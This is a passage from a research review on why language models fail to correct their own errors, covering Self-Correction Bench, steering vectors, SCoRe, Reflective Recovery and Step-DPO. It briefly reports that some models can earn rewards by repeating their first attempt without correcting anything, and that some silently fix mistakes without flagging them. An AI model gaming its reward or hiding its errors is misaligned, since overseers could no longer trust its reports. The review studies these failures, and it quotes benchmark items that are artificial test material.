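Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. People who write or choose example answers prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely show an assistant making a mistake and then correcting it. To test this, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm" in several training datasets. In four ordinary ones, including OpenAssistant and Tulu 3, the median example had none of these words and the 95th percentile was one. In two datasets of text by reasoning models, the medians ranged from 30 to 170. The counts are only a rough guide to corrections, since words like "But" have other uses.

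The models' replies show a similar pattern. On GSM8K-SC, the models used almost three times as many of these words when responding to a user's error as when continuing from their own.

Adding "Wait" after the model's error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less, raising accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 18% to about 60%. With "Wait", ordinary models came close to reasoning models. Averaged over the three datasets, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on its own errors rose from 57% to 90%, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 91% without the added word.

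However, every item in these datasets contains an error, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. That risk is real, since urging Llama3-8B to look for faults also made it change more right answers to wrong ones. It matters in ordinary use because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong.

### The conversational-role direction

Tsui then looked inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for whatever was holding back the corrections. For each item, Tsui ran both versions and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the error. The wording is identical, so averaging the differences between the two states should leave mainly the effect of whose turn the error is in:

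$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(h_{own}^{(i)} - h_{user}^{(i)}\right)$$

Tsui calls $d$ the conversational-role direction. From the middle layers onwards, the directions from different datasets were significantly more similar than expected by chance, so $d$ does not depend much on the subject of the error.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, Tsui took items with the error in the model's answer and subtracted a multiple of $d$ from the residual stream, only at layer 13 and only at the last token of the error. This pushes the state towards what it would have been if the user had made the error. The model then continues normally. Tsui calculated $d$ from GSM8K-SC and used it on all three datasets, with a random vector of the same length as a control. The table shows accuracy on the model's own errors. The last column gives accuracy on the user's errors for comparison.

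| Model and dataset | No steering | Random vector, strength 3 | Role direction, strength 3 | Role direction, strength 5 | User's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K-SC | 2% | 2% | 26% | 31% | 65% |
| Llama, SCLI5 | 14% | 0% | 49% | 27% | 80% |
| Llama, PRM800K-SC | 2% | 2% | 13% | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen, GSM8K-SC | 19% | 19% | 31% | 61% | 90% |
| Qwen, SCLI5 | 56% | 60% | 63% | 66% | 68% |
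| Qwen, PRM800K-SC | 14% | 15% | 21% | 27% | 58% |

At strength 3, the role direction beat the random vector in every row, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one. The exception was Qwen on SCLI5, where the model already corrected most of its own errors and had little room to improve. The direction also worked on the two datasets that Tsui had not used to calculate it. But much of the blind spot remained. On GSM8K-SC, steering at strength 3 closed 38% of the gap between the model's own errors and the user's for Llama, and 18% for Qwen.

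Steering too strongly can undo some of the gain. At strength 5, Llama's accuracy on SCLI5 fell back from 49% to 27%. Llama also occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if its own text were a user's message that needed a reply. Qwen kept improving on GSM8K-SC, but steering it in the opposite direction at the same strength also raised its accuracy, from 19% to 28%, so some of the gain may come from the disturbance itself rather than its direction.

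Moving the error into the user's message changes both the role label and the turn in which the error appears. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes, so Tsui does not claim that $d$ represents authorship itself.

"Wait" could work by moving the model's state in the same direction. To check, Tsui measured how far adding the word shifted the state at layer 13 along $d$, in units of steering strength. If $\Delta h$ is the whole shift, the part along $d$ is

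$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\Delta h \cdot d}{d \cdot d}$$

The average shift towards the user's side matched a strength of only 0.09 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen. Even a strength of 1 raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC by less than two percentage points, so a shift this small can't explain why "Wait" helps so much. On PRM800K-SC, the word alone raised Llama's accuracy from 2% to 19%, slightly above its accuracy when the same errors were in the user's message.

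"Wait" therefore seems to work through a separate mechanism. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text during pretraining that such words tend to come before a writer reconsiders something. The measurement covers only one layer, so the two mechanisms could still converge in later layers.

### Fine-tuning on 5,306 reasoning traces

If a lack of corrections in the training data causes the blind spot, adding some should reduce it. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA for two passes over 5,306 traces (chains of thought with their answers) from the Mixture-of-Thoughts dataset. The next table compares the fine-tuned model with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on about 600,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. Each cell gives accuracy on the user's errors, then on the model's own.

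| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | After 5,306 traces | After 600,000 R1 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 80%, 14% | 68%, 62% | 91%, 46% |
| GSM8K-SC | 65%, 2% | 56%, 36% | 69%, 60% |
| PRM800K-SC | 18%, 2% | 30%, 23% | 49%, 49% |

The 5,306 traces lowered the average blind spot from about 90% to 22%, which Tsui reports as a 76.0% reduction. Part of the drop occurred because the model became worse at correcting the user's errors on SCLI5 and GSM8K-SC, which shrinks the blind spot without any improvement on the model's own errors. If accuracy on the user's errors in GSM8K-SC had stayed at 65%, the blind spot there would have been 44% instead of 35%. Most of the drop still reflects real improvement, since the model corrected many more of its own errors on all three datasets.

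More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, because Tsui kept only those of up to 1,024 tokens and mathematical traces tend to be longer. The model still got better at correcting mathematical errors, which suggests that it learned a general habit of correction. A further comparison suggested that much of the reduction came from the error-correcting content of the traces. That comparison is imperfect because the remaining text still included steps ruling out wrong multiple-choice options, which is a kind of trial and correction. The experiment shows that such traces can reduce the blind spot, but it doesn't prove that their absence caused it.

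DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model was trained on more than a hundred times as many examples as Tsui's, but its average blind spot is almost the same, at 21%. It does correct far more of its own mathematical errors, 60% against 36% on GSM8K-SC and 49% against 23% on PRM800K-SC. A small dataset may be enough to make a model treat its own errors more like a user's, while fixing either kind takes more training or a stronger model. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version did slightly better on its own errors than on the user's in both mathematics datasets.

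Models trained to reason don't necessarily correct their own errors in every mode. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of thought, using the same weights. Qwen3-14B corrected 84% of its own errors on average with thinking on, but only 12% with thinking off. With thinking off, it corrected fewer than 1% on SCLI5, where the errors are as plain as 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui concludes that the chat format puts the model into one of two patterns of behaviour, so training both modes together did not remove the blind spot. A test of trained self-correction should therefore cover every mode people will use.

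### Pointing out an error or working around it

A model can also reach the right answer without mentioning the mistake, so Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, gave credit only when a model explicitly identified a false claim as wrong. They inserted the claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's own reasoning and then asked the model to audit that reasoning. In some versions they first repeated the claim verbatim in a user's message, a calculator's output, or a block labelled as the system's memory.

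The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of them, at least one outside label significantly increased explicit corrections, and the best label in each raised the correction rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. On mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B never flagged the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but flagged it 87% of the time when it was also in the memory block. GPT-4o's rate rose from 40% to 90% when the claim also appeared in a user's message. These rates come from problems chosen because the model had already let the claim pass once, so they don't show how common the failure is.

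Repeating the claim inside the reasoning of Qwen2.5-72B raised explicit corrections by only 7 points, so the attention that repetition draws to the claim is not enough to explain the gain. Setting the claim apart with brackets or a neutral tag raised the rate from 17% to between 33% and 40%, and the memory block raised it to 70%. The block's name made some difference too, as a nonsense name in the same position worked less well than "memory".

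The labels made little difference to the final answers. The models often recalculated and got the right result without mentioning the false claim, wherever it appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check the claim but have not learned to treat part of their own reasoning as a separate statement they can reject.

In Tsui's test, moving the error changed accuracy a lot. The instruction to audit probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. It encourages recalculation, and every model in the later study received it, whereas Tsui's models had no such prompt and often just carried on. A silent repair may be good enough for someone who only wants the final answer, but it is less useful if another program has already copied the 96 from the model's reasoning.

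The two studies also disagree about "Wait". Chen and colleagues consider the word incidental because, in 10 of the 12 combinations, repeating the claim in a user's message worked at least as well without "Wait" as with it. But in their experiment the word was always in a user's message, where the role had already changed. Tsui put it in the model's own turn and still saw a large effect. Both results make sense if a change of role and the word "Wait" can each prompt a correction.

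### Errors the models made themselves

The main limitation of *Self-Correction Bench* is that its errors were inserted. A model may easily spot a mistake it would never have made, and training on inserted errors may not help a model correct its own. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how often models overlook correctable errors in normal use.

Tsui also collected errors that small Llama and Qwen models had actually made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, caught about 14 of 130 factual errors, and was certainly able to correct those. The test doesn't show whether it lacked the knowledge to correct the other 116 or had it and failed to use it, so the percentages are a lower bound on the share of errors the models were able to correct.

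Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, got around this problem by testing the knowledge separately. They asked models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They kept a wrong answer, such as Hillary Clinton, only if the model ruled it out when asked separately where she was born. They then put the answer back in the model's turn and let the model continue. They counted a retraction if the model acknowledged that the answer was wrong or did not fit the question, even if it never found a better one.

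The models seldom retracted their wrong answers. On these questions about professions and birthplaces, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers, and two other models of similar size retracted 11% and 13%. On questions asking for the child of a named parent, the same three models retracted between 1.5% and 15%. Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53% on the profession and birthplace questions. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which retract statements often.

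To find out why, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, on 2,400 right and wrong answers to trivia and science questions. They call its output the model's belief about whether an answer is correct. On the models' own answers, the probe was poor at predicting whether an answer was right but much better at predicting whether the model would retract it. So right after a model gave an answer, its internal state could mark the answer as correct even though the model would contradict it when asked a separate question. Three measures of the model's uncertainty predicted retraction hardly better than chance.

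Yang and Jia then steered the models along the average difference between right and wrong answers in the trivia set. They applied the vector only at the last token of the answer, across several layers. Steering towards "correct" nearly eliminated retractions. Steering towards "wrong" made all three models retract more than 70% of the time, and they retracted right answers as well as wrong ones. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,202 answers, half of them right. The last column follows from the precision that Yang and Jia report, which is the share of retracted answers that were wrong.

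| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26% | 3% |
| The word "is" added after the answer | 57% | 12% |
| Steered towards "wrong" | 93% | 87% |
| Steered according to a separate probe | 74% | 18% |
| Fine-tuned | 85% | 24% |

The second row shows that retraction can depend heavily on whether the model keeps writing. Unchanged, Llama ended its reply right after the answer 74% of the time, which left no chance for a retraction. Adding "is" forced it to say more about Hillary Clinton, such as where she was born, and retractions of wrong answers more than doubled. Adding "is" didn't help on the questions about parents, so stopping early is only part of the explanation. Steering still had a large effect when "is" was added. Yang and Jia copied parts of the steered model's internal state into the unsteered one and traced most of that effect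 to the information that later tokens take from the answer, and much less of it to how strongly those tokens attend to the answer.

For the fourth row, Yang and Jia trained a separate probe on Llama's own right and wrong answers and used its prediction to choose which way to steer the model on each answer. The probe was 82% accurate. Its errors limit how selective this method can be, because each one steers the model the wrong way.

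The fine-tuning used LoRA and very simple examples, which added "is the correct answer" after right answers and "is not the correct answer" after wrong ones. The model then retracted 508 of its 601 wrong answers (85%), up from 155 (26%). It also retracted 142 of its 601 right answers, up from 17, so precision fell from 90% to 78%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The original steering vector still worked on the fine-tuned model, and the original probe predicted more accurately whether answers were right. This suggests that the training made the model's internal judgment of its answers more accurate, rather than only teaching it a phrase. But the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions, so the result is limited evidence that the skill carries over to other subjects.

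Yang and Jia tried the steering on mathematics in a small experiment. They took 188 wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B to GSM8K problems, had GPT-4.1 mark the first wrong token in each, and steered at that token and the nine before it. In one problem, a computer restarts 40% of the way through a download, which then has to begin again. Llama had written that 60% of the file remained. After steering towards "wrong", it added that the download had to restart from the beginning, so the whole file remained. Steering towards "wrong" led to the right answer in 38% of the 188 cases. Steering towards "correct" should have discouraged any correction, but it led to the right answer in 18%, which suggests that disturbing the model at the point of error sometimes helps by luck. The difference of 20 percentage points is a fairer estimate of what the vector adds. Achieving this gain required a stronger model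 to locate the errors first.

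## Training on inserted errors and training on the model's own errors

Researchers who teach self-correction by example can insert mistakes into correct solutions or collect mistakes the model has made itself. Inserting mistakes is easy and lets researchers control what goes wrong, but models trained this way can learn to correct inserted errors almost perfectly and still miss most of their own. Training on a model's own errors has worked better, though the gains are often small. It can fail if the model no longer makes the errors it is trained on, or if it can be rewarded without correcting anything.

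### A planted mistake in a multiplication

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) adapts an idea from self-driving cars to chains of thought. A driving program trained only on good driving has no examples of how to get back to the middle of the lane, so its small errors build up. Engineers have dealt with this by shifting the camera's position in the training data and training the program to steer back.

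One of their examples multiplies 1,234 by 5,678. The trace multiplies 1,234 by each digit of 5,678, which gives 9,872, 8,638, 7,404 and 6,170, then appends the right number of zeros to each result and adds them up. The first addition contains an inserted error.

| Step in the trace | Does the model learn to write it? |
|---|---|
| 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252 | No |
| "Ah! I made a mistake" | Yes |
| 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252 | Yes |
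| 96,252 + 740,400 = 836,652 | Yes |
| 836,652 + 6,170,000 = 7,006,652 | Yes |

The leftmost column of the first addition adds up to 9, but is 10 in the inserted error. Loss masking keeps the model from learning to write the incorrect line.

Wu and colleagues trained three small models (Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B) to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. For each model and task, they trained one version only on correct traces and another on a mixture in which 20% of the traces contained one to four errors inserted at random places.

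They also designed the planted errors to be realistic. They looked at the multiplication mistakes that models made after training on correct traces, and wrote a program that makes six similar kinds, such as a wrong carry or a changed digit. For each real mistake they tested, the program generated 10,000 errors for the same step. These included the exact wrong line for 95.3% of Qwen's mistakes, 99.0% of Gemma's and 96.0% of Llama's.

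### Recognising real mistakes

To test the models, Wu and colleagues cut a trace just after its first error and had the model trained on planted errors continue it. They counted the error as recognised if the next line was the phrase admitting a mistake, and as corrected if the line after that was right. Some traces contained planted errors, while others contained real errors made by the version of the same model that had learned only from correct traces.

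| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

Wu and colleagues report that when a model recognised an error without correcting it, it almost always wrote the same wrong line again. This is hard to reconcile with their multiplication results for Qwen. Out of 100 real errors, Qwen recognised 78 and corrected 40, which leaves 38 recognised but not corrected. It repeated the original error in 25% of the 60 cases it failed to correct, or 15 cases, so repeats could account for at most about 40% of those 38.

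The training improved final-answer accuracy only a little. On multiplication, accuracy rose by less than 5 percentage points for every model. On Sudoku, it rose by roughly 10 points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

Wu and colleagues first suspected that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it, so learning to check would not help much. They chose Sudoku because a move is much easier to check than to find. The larger gains on Sudoku suggest that the difficulty of checking matters somewhat, but it can't be the main problem, because Qwen's recognition of real errors was worst on Sudoku.

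Their preferred explanation is that a model's real errors depend on the context in a way that planted ones do not. In the example above, the planted 106,252 probably appears where the model would have written 96,252, so it conflicts with the model's prediction. When the model makes a real error, the wrong figure is what it predicts in that context. Planted errors can therefore give the model little practice at doubting figures it would have chosen itself, even if they include nearly every wrong line it would write. This would also explain the repeats, since a model that recalculates a step in the same way will tend to get the same result. Sampling more randomly, which makes a different second answer more likely, did not significantly improve correction.

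The experiment's models are tiny by current standards, and its scoring gives no credit for noticing an error a few lines later. The real errors came from a model closely related to the tested one, so they only approximate the tested model's own errors. Wu and colleagues conclude that their results help explain the success of reinforcement learning, but they did not use it to train a model on the same tasks. The results are strong evidence against training on this kind of planted error and only indirect evidence for training on a model's own errors.

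### SCoRe and errors that go out of date

Google DeepMind researchers had encountered a similar problem a year earlier while training a model on its own errors. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, SCoRe, which they first released in 2024. At the time, prompting alone had mostly failed to produce intrinsic self-correction.

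In SCoRe, the model answers a question and is then told that there might be an error in its solution, whether or not there is one. In one example, *n* leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the model has to find the remainder of (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6). On its first attempt, the model correctly reduces this to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but gives the remainder as 1. On its second, it replaces the 8 with 1, which has the same remainder, and gets 4 × 6 × 1 = 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

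Before developing SCoRe, the researchers tried supervised fine-tuning. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash make two attempts at problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, and built two kinds of training data from the answers. One kept only the cases where the second attempt corrected the first. The other paired a wrong attempt with a separate right one. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The table gives results on 500 test problems. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

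| Version of Gemini 1.5 Flash | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| SFT on paired attempts | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
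| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues found two reasons why supervised fine-tuning worked poorly. The first is that training changed the model's errors, so they no longer matched its earlier errors in the data. During training on paired attempts, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts from before training, including attempts at new problems, but worse at correcting its current first attempts.

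The second reason is that the model can collapse into repeating its first attempt with little or no change, as the fine-tuned models often did. The clearest case is the fifth row of the table, where the second attempt never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

Reinforcement learning deals with the mismatch because the model always practises on attempts it has just made, but it does not prevent the collapse. If the reward depends on whether the second attempt is right, the model can earn it by learning to correct its first attempt, or by getting the first attempt right and repeating it. Both work equally well on the training problems, and in the researchers' tests, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning drifted towards repeating their first attempt.

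SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and heavily penalises any change in how the model writes its first. The model can't improve its first attempts much under this penalty, so the way to a higher reward is to write better second ones. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is 10. The reward for the second attempt is 1 + 10 = 11 if it corrects a wrong answer, 1 if it keeps a right answer, 0 if both attempts are wrong, and −10 if it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

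The training rewards the first attempt only for its own correctness, so it gives the model no direct incentive to answer wrongly at first and then earn the bonus for correcting itself.

### Where SCoRe's gains came from

The reported 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on MATH is the difference between the trained model's 4.4-point gain between attempts and the original model's 11.2-point loss. The trained model's final answers scored 11.8 points higher than the original model's first answers, and 7.4 of those points came from better first attempts.

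On mathematics, SCoRe raised the model's chance of keeping a right answer in its second attempt from 70% to 98%, and its chance of correcting a wrong one from about 10% to 14.5%. Yang and colleagues use these two rates to measure selectivity. The rates show that SCoRe mainly taught the model to stop changing right answers to wrong ones, and that the model still failed to correct most of its wrong answers.

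The coding result is better evidence that the model learned to correct its errors. The researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short programming problems, MBPP, and tested it on another, HumanEval. The original model solved 53.7% of the test problems on its first attempt and 56.7% on its second. After SCoRe, it solved 52.4% and then 64.6%, and the share of wrong programs it corrected rose from about 17% to 32%. Its first attempts did not improve, so the whole gain came from revision.

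The mismatch between old errors and current ones also appeared in coding. Fine-tuning on paired attempts did nearly as well as SCoRe at repairing faulty programs written by another model, at 59.8% against 60.6%. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs on HumanEval, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. Testing only on a fixed set of errors would have made the two methods look about equally good.

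SCoRe's 4.4-point gain on MATH fell to 2.2 points without the first stage, 2.6 without the bonus, and 0.2 when the model did not practise on fresh first attempts. These drops amount to between 9 and 21 of the 500 problems, so their order is uncertain, but the drop without fresh first attempts fits the rest of the evidence.

The skill carried over only weakly to other mathematics tests. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model gained 2.3 points between attempts on a variant of MATH and 1.3 on a much harder test, where it still got only 5.2% right. When the researchers let the trained Gemini model revise up to ten times, accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off.

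### Restarting from a failed attempt

SCoRe trains a model to revise a finished answer. Reasoning models do much of their correcting before they reach an answer. Two methods from 2026 train this earlier correction by starting the model partway through one of its own failed attempts.

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) address the problem that a model learns almost nothing from questions it nearly always gets right. This happens because their reinforcement learning method compares several attempts at the same question and learns from the differences in reward. If a model makes 16 attempts with a 95% chance of success on each, there is a 44% chance that all of them are right, which leaves no differences to learn from.

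The researchers took 2,147 MATH questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model had answered correctly in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. In one failed attempt at each question, they looked for a point from which the model recovered about half the time, and then trained the model from that point. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. The same training from the start of the same questions reached 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new, harder questions reached 44.0%.

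The trained model also recovered better from misleading early reasoning, but it became slightly more likely to abandon early reasoning that was correct. The model eventually stopped improving, but collecting new failures from the updated model brought further gains. This again suggests that a model's old errors become less useful for training as the model changes.

In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a model similar practice through supervised fine-tuning, which is simpler to run. They had the model attempt about 3,000 hard mathematics problems eight times each, cut every failed attempt in half, and had the model continue five times from the cut. They then trained the model on the continuations that reached the right answer, masking the first half.

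The baseline, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), trains the model on its own attempts that were right from the start. Both methods used 6,000 traces, so that the models compared were trained on the same amount of their own successful work. The models are versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and each cell gives accuracy before training, after RFT and after Reflective Recovery.

| Test | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
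|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 30.0%, 34.7%, 37.5% | 40.0%, 43.3%, 45.3% |
| Minerva (mathematics) | 37.6%, 46.7%, 47.8% | 43.8%, 47.4%, 50.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 34.4%, 35.0%, 36.5% | 48.3%, 53.1%, 55.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 49.1%, 49.7%, 50.3% | 57.5%, 59.4%, 60.3% |

Reflective Recovery beat RFT in every comparison, including three further tests for each model, but by only 0.3 to 3.3 points. RFT also produced much of the improvement over the original model. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, the smaller model's 2.8-point advantage amounts to less than one problem. The consistency of the gains is more convincing than the size of any one of them. The small gains in coding and science are also encouraging, because all the training problems were mathematical.

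The researchers also argue that their method keeps improving with more data, whereas RFT gets worse. With 10,000 traces, RFT fell to 30.0% on AIME 2025, while Reflective Recovery reached 43.3%. But the 43.3% depended on a second round of data, taken from problems on which the first restart had also failed. In the 10,000-trace comparison, the version without this second round scored 33.3%, down from 40.0% in the 8,000-trace comparison. Both methods' scores on one of the coding tests also fell at 10,000 traces, perhaps because the model was specialising in mathematics.

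It is less clear that the model learned to correct errors. The first half of a failed attempt may contain no error, since the mistake could come later. On AIME 2024, the trained model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the RFT model, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. This change in style is consistent with more correction, but the counts don't measure how many of the revisions were right. Unlike Kim and colleagues, Chen and colleagues did not report a direct test of recovery from known errors.

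### Choosing a correction over the next wrong step

A third method from 2026 works on single steps and uses preference training. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) calls it Self-Fix Step-DPO. It has two stages:

1. The model sees a solution that is correct so far and learns to prefer a right next step to a wrong one. This is an existing method, Step-DPO.
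2. The model sees the same solution with the wrong step already in place. It learns to prefer a phrase such as "Wait, this doesn't seem right" followed by the right step, and the rejected text is the step that originally followed the mistake.

A variant adds an explanation of the mistake, written by GPT-4o, between the phrase and the correction.

One example shows the kind of revision the method aims for. Courtney says that 48 people attended a concert, and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20%. Before training, Qwen2 7B took 20% off 48, got 38.4, and rounded to 38. After training with explanations, it got 38.4 again but noted that the number of people must be whole. It then recognized that it had wrongly assumed the 20% applied to Courtney's figure. If it applies to the true number *x*, then 1.2*x* = 48 and *x* = 40.

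In seven models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, Step-DPO alone raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points over four test sets. Adding a stage that teaches correction brought the gain to 2.3 points, or 2.6 with explanations, so that stage added about one point.

Two of the four test sets, one from Chinese university entrance exams and one from undergraduate science and engineering courses, differed from the training problems. The largest gains on these sets were 10.9 and 8.8 points, both for Qwen2.5-Math 7B, but Step-DPO alone had already given that model 9.6 and 7.7. The correction stage usually helped a little. Both sets consist of problems with definite answers and clear steps, so the results don't show whether the skill would carry over to tasks like revising an argument.

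The researchers also compared their method with two earlier ones, LEMMA and S²R, on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is the share of wrong steps that the model flagged.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | GSM8K | Wrong steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.4% | 86.2% | not given |
| LEMMA | 48.5% | 83.3% | 49.9% |
| S²R | 48.7% | 84.4% | 54.6% |
| Step-DPO alone | 51.8% | 86.4% | not given |
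| Self-Fix Step-DPO | 51.0% | 86.7% | 33.2% |
| Self-Fix Step-DPO with explanations | 51.7% | 87.1% | 35.9% |

LEMMA and S²R flagged more of the errors but left the model less accurate than before training. In one problem, 11 football players each pass to each of the other ten three times, which makes 11 × 10 × 3 = 330 passes. The LEMMA model reached 330 while rechecking its work, then went back to 165. A high rate of catching errors is therefore a poor goal on its own, because it doesn't count the correct steps a model abandons. Step-DPO alone also beat both earlier methods in the table, so the correction stage doesn't explain that improvement.

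This method trained all seven models on the same 8,416 examples, which the researchers built from an existing dataset of wrong steps, whereas Reflective Recovery uses each model's own errors. The results show that errors from another source can help a little, at least when they come from real attempts and the model has first practised choosing good steps. The researchers did not test whether each model's own errors would have worked better.

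### Own errors with someone else's corrections

Even training on the model's own current errors may not be enough. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) started with failed attempts by Qwen3 4B and 8B. They had GPT-5.6 Sol mark an error in each attempt and write an instruction for repairing it. They then gave a copy of the Qwen model the instruction and a full worked solution, and had it continue from the error. They fine-tuned the original model on only the continuations that reached the right answer and made sense without the solution.

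On new questions, the fine-tuned models assigned a higher probability to such corrections. But when they had to continue from an error without help, they recovered less often than models trained by the researchers' ordinary method, which used none of these corrections. Training with the most corrections also lowered accuracy on five mathematics competitions, by 7.25 points for the 4B model and 2.42 for the 8B model compared with no training.

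This small pilot had only 25 test questions for one model and 20 for the other, and the untrained models already got 86% to 92% of them right, which left little room for improvement. The loss of accuracy on the competitions is harder to dismiss. In a further experiment on the 4B model, Qiu and Agarwal traced that loss to the text of the corrections.

This failure may be due to how the corrections were written. In Reflective Recovery, the model wrote its corrections with only the information it would have during use. In this experiment, the model wrote them while reading the solution, and the trained model had to imitate them without it. If this is the reason for the failure, both the errors and the corrections need to be ones the model could produce unaided. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of correction on the same errors.

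In a separate test, the researchers asked copies of the model to judge whether an attempt was correct so far. Even when given the worked solution, the copies flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error. But the solution raised the 4B model's success rate from 66.0% to 88.5% when it had to continue from an error. A model can evidently get back to the right answer without identifying the error, so a rise in accuracy after training doesn't show that the model has learned to find its mistakes.

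### Why 5,306 reasoning traces seemed to be enough

In *Self-Correction Bench*, fine-tuning on just 5,306 reasoning traces cut Llama 3.1 8B's blind spot by 76%. Despite the apparent conflict, this result is compatible with those above, because they come from training on different errors and measure different outcomes.

Wu and colleagues inserted random errors into correct solutions and followed each with the same short phrase. The 5,306 traces came from a reasoning model that made its own errors while working on real problems, then doubted and corrected itself in many different ways. These traces were probably better examples than the inserted errors of how a model finds and repairs a mistake in context, although the errors in them weren't Llama's own.

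The difference in outcomes matters more. Wu and colleagues' models did very well on inserted errors and failed only on their own. The 76% figure covers only errors that someone had inserted in the model's turn, so it doesn't show whether the model can correct its own. Even the benchmark's most realistic errors, taken from attempts at hard problems, came from another model.

The same doubt applies to fine-tuning on staged examples in which a model wanders off topic and restarts, since the model didn't wander off on its own. Researchers could settle it for the 5,306 traces by collecting the errors that Llama still makes after the fine-tuning, checking separately that it has the knowledge to correct them, and counting how many it corrects as it writes. They would also need to count the correct answers it abandons, which *Self-Correction Bench* does not measure.

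## Steering vectors that make a model reconsider

Steering along the conversational-role direction made ordinary models correct more planted errors in their own answers. Reasoning models already reconsider often, and researchers have found directions that increase or decrease this behavior. Increasing it makes a model write much more but hardly changes its accuracy. Vectors have raised accuracy more when researchers trained them or used them during training, but better revision may not be the reason.

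The three uses differ in what is left after someone takes the vector away.

| Use of the vector | Where the vector comes from | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| Added while the model runs | Averages of the model's internal states | The original model |
| Trained as extra parameters | Reinforcement learning, with the original weights frozen | The original model |
| Used as a signal while training the weights | Averages of internal states | A changed model |

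Only the last use changes the model's own weights. Trained vectors can still have a lasting effect, because a developer can save them as part of the model.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes a partial exception to the first row. Removing a direction $d$ from the internal state, instead of adding a vector to it, is a linear operation. A developer can therefore build it into each weight matrix that writes to the residual stream:

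$$W' = W - d\,d^{\top}W$$

An added vector is the same for every input, so no change to these matrices can reproduce it. It would need its own stored parameter, such as a trained vector.

### A vector from just before the backtracking

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. They had the model work through 300 questions, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which the model backtracked. Their steering vector is the model's mean internal state shortly before backtracking, minus its mean internal state over all the sentences.

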